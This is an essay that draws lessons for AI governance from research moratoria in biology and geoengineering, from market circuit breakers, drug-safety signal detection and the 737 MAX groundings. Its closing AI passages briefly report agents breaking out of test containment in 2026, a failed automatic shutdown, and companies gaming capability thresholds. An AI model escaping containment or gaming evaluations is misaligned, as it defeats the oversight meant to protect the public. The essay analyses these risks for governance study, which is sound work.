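In 1974 molecular biologists stopped a promising line of research before anyone had shown that it was dangerous, and they did so without inspectors or fines. In the two-company example, by contrast, rivals don't stop unless somebody can detect and punish cheating. Scientists in other fields have since tried to halt research in the same way, with mixed results.

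### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant* DNA, and to multiply it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned Paul Berg at Stanford to ask why he planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that might cause cancer in people, into *E. coli*. Berg dismissed the worry at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

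Berg went on to chair a committee of eleven scientists, who published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new combinations of antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

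Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should go ahead with suitable containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

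| Level | Experiments | Main precautions, each adding to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New kinds of organism that, on the available evidence, would not be much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
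| Moderate risk | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure to keep air from leaking out, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High risk | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and with toxin genes.

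The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders on 23 June 1976, with physical containment levels from P1 to P4. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were by then "losing their hold on the scientists". Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none.

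### Why the levels mattered more than the halt

Researchers learn little from a halt about whether a danger is real, because it also stops the experiments that could provide evidence. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". The answer was graded containment, which let researchers keep experimenting in conditions that made an accidental escape unlikely, and change those conditions as they learned. If they developed a safer strain of bacteria, for example, they could sometimes do the same experiment in a less secure laboratory.

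*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH loosened its rules. NIH published a revised version of the guidelines in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12. By 1982 many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

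The alarm was largely false, but NIH took five years to lift the restrictions on the most common work. Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. NIH had also consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The 1978 version added a revision procedure that required NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an open meeting, after which the director decided. AI developers could include a similar procedure when they first set a limit.

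The burden of the false alarm was bearable because most researchers had to work more carefully but did not have to stop. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale had warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer (described in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). His objection applies much more strongly to a long ban than to gloves and safety cabinets. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how biotechnology firms around Boston embraced local regulation because it was predictable, and how the number of local laws grew even as worries about the hazards faded.

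### The questions Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar mostly discussed whether a dangerous organism could escape from a laboratory. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the organisers excluded biosecurity and ethics, and that participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Disputes over genetically modified crops later reopened many of these questions. The people who wrote the recommendations also stood to gain from permissive rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private".

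According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the Asilomar conference reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the regulation of new technologies. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut sees this model of self-regulation, more than any specific rule, as the conference's real legacy.

The neglect of weapons looks like the worst omission in hindsight. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at the Asilomar conference. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly running a weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

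The narrow agenda had one advantage, which was that the restrictions had a natural end, because experiments could show whether K-12 would survive outside the laboratory. No experiment can show whether a society wants modified crops. A moratorium on a narrow technical question is easier to end properly, but the public may not accept the result if its own questions were never asked.

### Pathogens made more dangerous

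In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both of them, announced a 60-day pause in such work so that governments and the public could discuss it.

The pause lasted a year. The letter announcing it gave no criteria for resuming research, and in January 2013 the researchers themselves declared that the pause had met its aims in many countries. They asked laboratories in the United States, or with American funding, to wait for government guidelines, which followed in February. Both studies had already been published in journals when the pause ended.

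The US government imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents that summer with anthrax and other pathogens in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten, including five on MERS. Researchers needed some of the MERS work to study the disease in animals, so the pause had probably been defined too broadly.

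The pause was to last until the federal government adopted a new policy based on a study of risks and benefits. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when a review process known as P3CO replaced it. Before a project could be funded under P3CO, a government panel judged whether its benefits justified its risks. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to refer.

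On 5 May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It permanently bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could significantly harm society. An independent panel will review borderline projects. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

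NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps paused projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up a panel to consider them. NIH gives 120 days for the guidance, although the policy allows 180. When these conditions are met depends entirely on how quickly officials work, so a harmless project can stay paused because the panel doesn't exist yet.

The new rules also change how researchers recognise a dangerous experiment. Earlier policy relied mainly on a list of pathogens, while the new policy can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It can therefore cover viruses that nobody had thought to list. But researchers must first judge their own work, and the panel may audit up to 25% of their "no" answers each year.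 Even at that maximum rate, a researcher who wrongly answered "no" once a year for four years would have about a 32% chance of avoiding every audit (0.75⁴).

Microbiologists think the categories are too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather see investment in safe facilities and training than a ban on research into detecting and treating illness. His proposal is close to Asilomar's approach. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against such experiments, welcomes the ban. There is a case for a ban here that did not exist for K-12. These experiments may deliberately create something that could cause a pandemic, and even the best laboratories have accidents, so it may be best not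 to do them.

The policy has two large gaps. It does not cover purely private research, and extending it to do so would need further legal action. It also does not prohibit most purely computational work, including the use of models to design new biological agents. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit human embryos so that the changes pass to later generations. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium on such changes. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement.

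In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, largely in secret, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Nearly every specialist supported the moratorium, but it failed because one person with modest resources could ignore it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries published *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* in *Nature*. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Laboratory research could continue. Afterwards, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the arguments openly and found broad agreement among its own people. No treaty followed, but many countries already prohibited starting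 such pregnancies. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of a gene-edited baby outside He Jiankui's project. Low demand may explain this as much as the moratorium does, since parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos instead. But the restraint is weakening, and in 2025 American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. Three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium that same year.

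### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

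Nobody can yet make mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, in *Science*, that nobody should try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards it and had changed their minds. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

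Mirror life has by far the largest safety buffer of the cases here. No company sells a mirror organism and few careers depend on one, so researchers give up little by agreeing to a moratorium. The American policy of July 2026, issued 19 months after the *Science* article, already treats creating one as dangerous gain-of-function research. It is harder to decide where research should stop short of a complete organism. The moratorium will face its first real test when somebody wants to build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would help drug researchers make mirror molecules, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life.

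### Small experiments with the climate

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Large-scale use could alter rainfall and might be hard to stop safely. Two publicly announced experiments would have carried almost none of this physical risk, but neither took place.

In Britain, the SPICE project planned to send about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon. Its public funders used a *stage gate*, a point at which a project must satisfy an independent panel before it may go on. There were five criteria:

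- The test is safe.
- It complies with the law.
- The team has explained its purpose clearly.
- The team has considered future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them.
- The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on safety and legal compliance but asked for more work on the other criteria. The funders postponed the test in September, and more than 50 organisations campaigned against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application on the technology that had not been disclosed to the whole team. Laboratory work and modelling continued.

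Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's independent advisory committee recommended waiting for public discussion in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

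Critics were objecting to where the research might lead. By Collingridge's reasoning, even a harmless test may be one of the last points at which people can still influence the technology. But cancelling the tests prevented researchers from learning how particles spread and whether they would damage the ozone layer. That information would help people decide for or against geoengineering.

The halts to SPICE and SCoPEx also affected only researchers who had asked for permission. Make Sunsets, an American start-up with private money and no advisory committee, had little reason to wait. From 2022 it released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without approval, and Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 ARIA, a British public agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

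SPICE's criteria are the most useful part of this history for AI. Pre-release tests mostly address the first criterion, safety. A developer could pass all of them without asking members of the public whether they want AI systems that build their own successors.

### Why some moratoria held

| Case | Who could do the work | Control of funding | Visibility | Cost of waiting | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
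| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories | Strong | High, through journals | Seven months of selected experiments | Yes |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | A few dozen specialists | Partial | High | A year's delay | Yes |
| US pathogen pause, 2014–17 | Specialist laboratories | Strong in the US | High for public grants | Considerable for some MERS and influenza work | Yes, for US-funded work |
| Genome editing, to 2018 | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak | Low | Low for most, but fame for whoever went first | No |
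| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Growing | Fairly high | Low | Not yet tested |
| Solar geoengineering tests | Few research groups, but balloons are cheap | Strong for public projects | High | Lost data | Only for those who sought approval |

The successful moratoria had few participants, who mostly knew one another. They published in the same journals and sat on the committees that judged one another's grants, so anyone who violated a moratorium risked their career. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* argues that research culture and self-governance are central to how technologies develop, and the 1974 moratorium supports this. He Jiankui's experiment shows that shared norms are not enough when one person can do the work in secret.

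Governments used funding to turn a temporary agreement into a lasting rule. Scientists followed the 1974 request without funding conditions, but their commitment was fading within two years, when NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. Treaties can last longer but may lack a way to check compliance. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The convention bound states but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

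These are a few cases, and most are famous because somebody announced a stop. Fields that quietly avoided an experiment, or ignored a call to pause, are harder to find. The pattern is a reasonable guide to what helps, but it is not enough to establish that any one condition is necessary.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Supporters of an AI pause have cited these precedents. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter listed human cloning, germline modification and gain-of-function research among technologies that society had paused. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a fuller case in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), arguing that competition between countries does not make every useful technology inevitable. She pointed out that countries could have gained an advantage from genetically modifying people, yet hardly any tried, even without an explicit agreement.

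Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the analogy in *A Misleading Open Letter About Sci-Fi AI Dangers Ignores the Real Risks* (2023). They argued that containment was unlikely to work for AI because language models were much cheaper to build than nuclear weapons or clones, their cost was falling fast, and many people already knew how to make them.

They are right about copying existing models, which gets cheaper every year. Their argument is weaker for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. In this respect, frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA in 1974 more than genome editing in 2018. But a moratorium on frontier training would have to last long enough to be useful and end before cheaper methods let many more developers reach the same capability.

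AI differs most in how it is funded and how much developers lose by waiting. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research, whereas investors and customers fund frontier AI. A biologist in 1974 gave up some months of work, while an AI company that stops can lose revenue and its place in the market. Berg anticipated this problem in his own field. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

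That would be too pessimistic for AI if governments could find a substitute for control of grants. The closest substitute is control over access to large numbers of chips, which every frontier developer needs, but governments would have to create that power by law. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 did not require this power, but they were short, and each company decided when to end its own.

Unlike biologists, AI companies increasingly keep their methods private, which makes their work harder to monitor. But a very large data centre is easier to find than a few altered embryos.

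Graded containment carries over to AI more easily than a moratorium because developers can keep working behind stronger barriers. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. But biologists could loosen their rules as evidence accumulated because *E. coli* K-12 stayed much the same while they studied it. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria so that an escaped one would probably die. An AI agent that reaches the internet has no such weakness unless its developers can build one in, so containing it depends much more on the outer barriers, which several agents got through in 2026.

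## Automatic stops and safety monitoring in markets, medicine and transport

Stock exchanges may have only seconds to act in a crash, so they decide in advance how large a fall in prices will stop trading, and computers apply the rule. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and self-driving cars monitor products that people already use, but rely on human judgement to decide whether to stop them.

### Trading halts in the United States

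On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. American exchanges responded with the first *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading across the whole market after a sharp fall. A halt gives investors time to absorb the news and buyers time to come forward.

The present rule uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies. A computer compares the index every second with the previous day's closing value. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day and cannot start after 3:25 p.m.

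The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels.

| Rule adopted | Falls that halted trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then 12% and 19% | No halts |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then about 5.4% and 8.5% | The market closed early on 27 October 1997 after a fall of 7.2% |
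| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | No halt on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020 |

The 1997 rule went out of date within months because the exchanges had set it in points. The Dow rose, so by October a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. A fixed compute threshold for AI also goes out of date, but it becomes too loose rather than too strict, because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems without reaching it.

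In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within a week and a half, triggering a trading halt each time. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. The stock exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities at each halt. But CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the same index, halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the minute or so this took.

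The Working Group, made up of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found circuit breakers effective.

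This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Both groups represent the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody can know how trading would have gone on those mornings without them. Trading is usually most erratic just after the opening, so it might have settled down anyway. The index also fell further after all four halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether the exchanges had needed to stop so often when the economy was going through a real shock.

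### China's four-day rule

China's stock-market circuit breaker was in force for four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, it reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The market closed at 1:33 p.m. The next day the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule in a statement reprinted in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), saying that the halt had helped investors cool off and that the market needed time to adjust.

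Two days later the market fell even faster. The index had fallen 5% by about 9:42 a.m., trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the loss reached 7% after roughly two more minutes (Tang, 2016). Investors traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) reports that the regulator suspended the rule that evening and admitted that it had amplified volatility.

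Economists call this a *magnet effect*. An investor who sees the index approaching the limit has a reason to sell at once, because nobody can sell after the market closes (Monash Lens, *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2017). Each sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the circuit breaker, prices swing more and trading surges as the market nears the limit, so a halt becomes more likely. The paper also reports market data that support these predictions.

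The rule was probably not the only cause of China's crash. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and investors expected heavy selling. The first limit was also very low for such a volatile market. BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts slowed the market's move to a new price and contributed to volatility. Researchers disagree about how strong the magnet effect was.

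The Working Group found no magnet effect at the American limits of 7% and 13%. It reasoned that after each halt the index fell past 7% but stopped short of 13%, so neither limit seemed to attract it. But this argument is mostly about what happened after the halts, and the effect should appear just before them. The index fell at least 6% on only five days and reached 7% on four of them, which is too few cases to settle the question. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the index has never reached.

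The distance between limits may matter more than their exact level. In China, investors could trade again after the first halt, but a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling for the rest of the day. In the United States the distance is 13 points. In South Korea it is 12, because the limits there are 8%, 15% and 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the Korean exchange halted trading three minutes after the opening, its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). Ten halts suggest that 8% is too low for current conditions, but the rule has been workable in Korea.

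Another option is to trigger halts when volatility is high instead of at a particular price, which *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues would weaken the magnet effect.

### Could an AI threshold provoke a rush?

An AI company would have a similar reason to hurry if reaching a known threshold halted training at every company. Suppose governments agreed to stop all frontier training as soon as any model reached a log-perplexity of 0.70. A company that planned to start training in three months might start now, with less testing.

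Let *q* be the probability that the freeze arrives before the company's planned start, *V* what the company would lose by being caught, and *c* the cost of rushing. Rushing pays if:

*qV* > *c*

If *V* is 10 and *c* is 2, a company rushes once it thinks *q*, the chance of a freeze, is above 20%. As models approach the threshold, *q* rises and more companies rush, which brings the threshold closer. But if the freeze were so short that *V* was only 1, no company would gain by rushing, even if the freeze were certain.

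There is no direct evidence about training runs, because no such threshold has existed. But chip buyers have behaved this way. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls.

When a threshold applies to each model separately, one company's progress doesn't trigger a stop for the others, so companies have less reason to race. But a company may instead keep its model just below the threshold, as it might with a compute limit. This is useful if the model really is less dangerous, but not if the company has only found a way to get a lower score.

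Anthropic's 14-day wait should cause little rushing. It is short, it doesn't freeze anyone else, and it begins only when a model is finished, so starting training early doesn't avoid it. The same is true of the longer waits Amodei wants in law. Such a law could still cause a rush before it took effect if it exempted models already in training, so legislators would do better to apply it to any model not yet in use. A regulator could also keep the threshold secret, but then companies couldn't prepare safeguards for it, and outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator had applied it fairly.

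Exchanges also rehearse their circuit breakers, a practice that AI companies could copy cheaply. The systems that distribute American share prices run a circuit-breaker test four times a year. A 2022 rule filing with the SEC, the American markets regulator, requires the exchange that filed it to take part in every industry-wide test and to help prepare a report after any real halt. Such tests can find faults like the one that made OpenAI's automatic shutdown fail when staff needed it in September 2026.

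### How regulators find a signal in drug reports

A market circuit breaker is triggered by one public number, whereas drug regulators have to find a signal in scattered reports of illness. They need these reports because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case.

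After approval, regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and companies. They rarely know how many people took a drug without any problem, so they can't calculate how often it does harm. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) avoids this difficulty by comparing shares of reports:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new drug causes liver failure.

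| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports for the new drug and 0.5% of those for other drugs, so the PRR is 4.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis set out the usual criteria in 2001: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the number of reports departs from the number expected if the drug and the illness were unrelated. Here there are 20 reports where about 5 would be expected, and chi-squared is about 41, so the drug easily meets all three criteria.

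Evans and his colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in a British database and found 481 signals. About 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17% needed further investigation, so the method narrowed a large database to about 80 signals for regulators to follow up.

A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. Several biases can raise or lower it:

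- Missing reports: a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that doctors and patients typically failed to report 94% of side effects.
- Publicity: if a news story triples the reports of liver failure for the new drug, from 20 to 60, the PRR rises to 11.5 although the drug has harmed nobody else.
- Masking: suppose the comparison group gains an older drug with 2,000 reports, of which 1,500 are of liver failure. The PRR falls to about 1, and the signal disappears.
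- Dilution: if the new drug also attracts 3,000 reports of a harmless rash, liver failure falls to 0.5% of its reports and the PRR is again 1.

Regulators treat a signal as a reason to investigate. Assessors read the individual reports for other explanations, then look for studies that follow a known number of patients. Depending on the findings, regulators can add a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or remove it from sale.

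The method works best for rare illnesses. It is poor at detecting an increase in common ones, such as heart attacks, because doctors have little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after American approval, when a clinical trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Regulators could use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) on AI incident reports because, as with drugs, reliable usage figures are lacking. They could check, for example, whether unauthorised access makes up a larger share of the reports about one model than of the reports about others. But a drug keeps the same formula for decades while reports accumulate, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI model by the time 20 reports about it have come in. Analysts would then have to decide whether those reports apply to its successor.

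### Approving changes before they happen

Companies that sell medical software using AI must normally submit any significant change to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review, which is slow if they want to retrain a model every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a product together with a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes to it. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, for software that guides users through a heart scan.

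According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts. The company describes each change it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the software still detects at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of tests. If the updated software detects only 91%, the company can't install the update under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that would be a new purpose.

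The minimum score must stay fixed. Otherwise, small losses could add up from one update to the next, just as small upgrades could under a waiting period.

Developers of frontier models could use such plans for modest updates. A regulator might approve in advance any change that keeps a model's scores for dangerous capabilities below one stated level and the detection rate of its monitors above another. The developer could then release patches within those limits without asking permission each time, and the regulator could still refuse changes outside them.

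A plan would be much less useful for a new frontier model. The FDA can define an acceptable range because it knows what the software is for and how to measure whether it works, but it can't sensibly approve a general-purpose model's new abilities before anyone knows what they will be.

### The warning between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. On this flight the sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

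On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to their manuals, and Boeing began work on new software. On 3 December FAA staff completed an internal risk assessment. They estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the instructions to control the risk until the software was ready.

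The second crash came 14 weeks later, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down shortly after take-off for the same basic reason, killing 157 people. The public learned of the FAA's estimate only that December, when a House of Representatives committee released it.

The warning was correct and, if anything, too mild. The FAA's calculation assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond properly to the fault. By December, investigators knew of two crews who had faced it. One had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before it crashed, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the other had died in the crash. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in two such emergencies was only 2%.

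The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, with everything else unchanged, the expected number of accidents would rise from about 15 to about 150. FAA staff could have asked what crew failure rate would lead them to ground the aircraft, and whether they had good evidence that the true rate was lower.

Officials also compared the risk with an unusually expensive response. In January 2020, ten months before the eventual grounding ended, Boeing estimated that it would cost the company more than $18 billion. The FAA had cheaper options, such as requiring simulator training or restricting the aircraft to crews who had practised the emergency. But when the choice was only between leaving the fleet in service and grounding it, officials needed very strong evidence to act.

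Even after the second crash, the FAA was slower to act than other regulators. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the site linked the two crashes. The other regulators had acted as a precaution. They considered two similar crashes of a new model within five months enough reason to ground it, without proof of a common cause.

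The FAA let the MAX return on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, under several conditions:

- New software had to compare both sensors, act only once in each event, and leave pilots able to overpower it.
- A warning had to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed.
- Boeing and the airlines had to reroute some of the wiring that controlled the tail.
- Pilots had to train in a simulator with revised emergency procedures.
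- Airlines had to test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft before it carried passengers.

These restart conditions are unusually good because each one addresses a cause that investigators had identified, and an inspector can check whether an airline has met it. Other authorities made their own decisions. The European Union waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

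The FAA acted faster the next time, grounding 171 aircraft for inspection the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. It also limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. This production limit is a working example of a control that an outside authority loosens in small steps.

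Better analysis of the original design might have found the fault before anyone died. MCAS followed its specification on both flights, and the danger came from how the software, the sensor and the pilots interacted. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis is best at tracing accidents to broken parts in systems that behave predictably and don't learn. They recommend STPA, in which analysts model the whole system of control and look for ways it could become unsafe even if every part behaves as intended.

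The break-ins during Anthropic's tests fit this description quite well, since they began with a misunderstanding about internet access rather than a broken part. But Barrett and colleagues have so far applied the method only to a simple arrangement with one controller, not to groups of agents or AI systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for far more capable AI.

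### Self-driving cars

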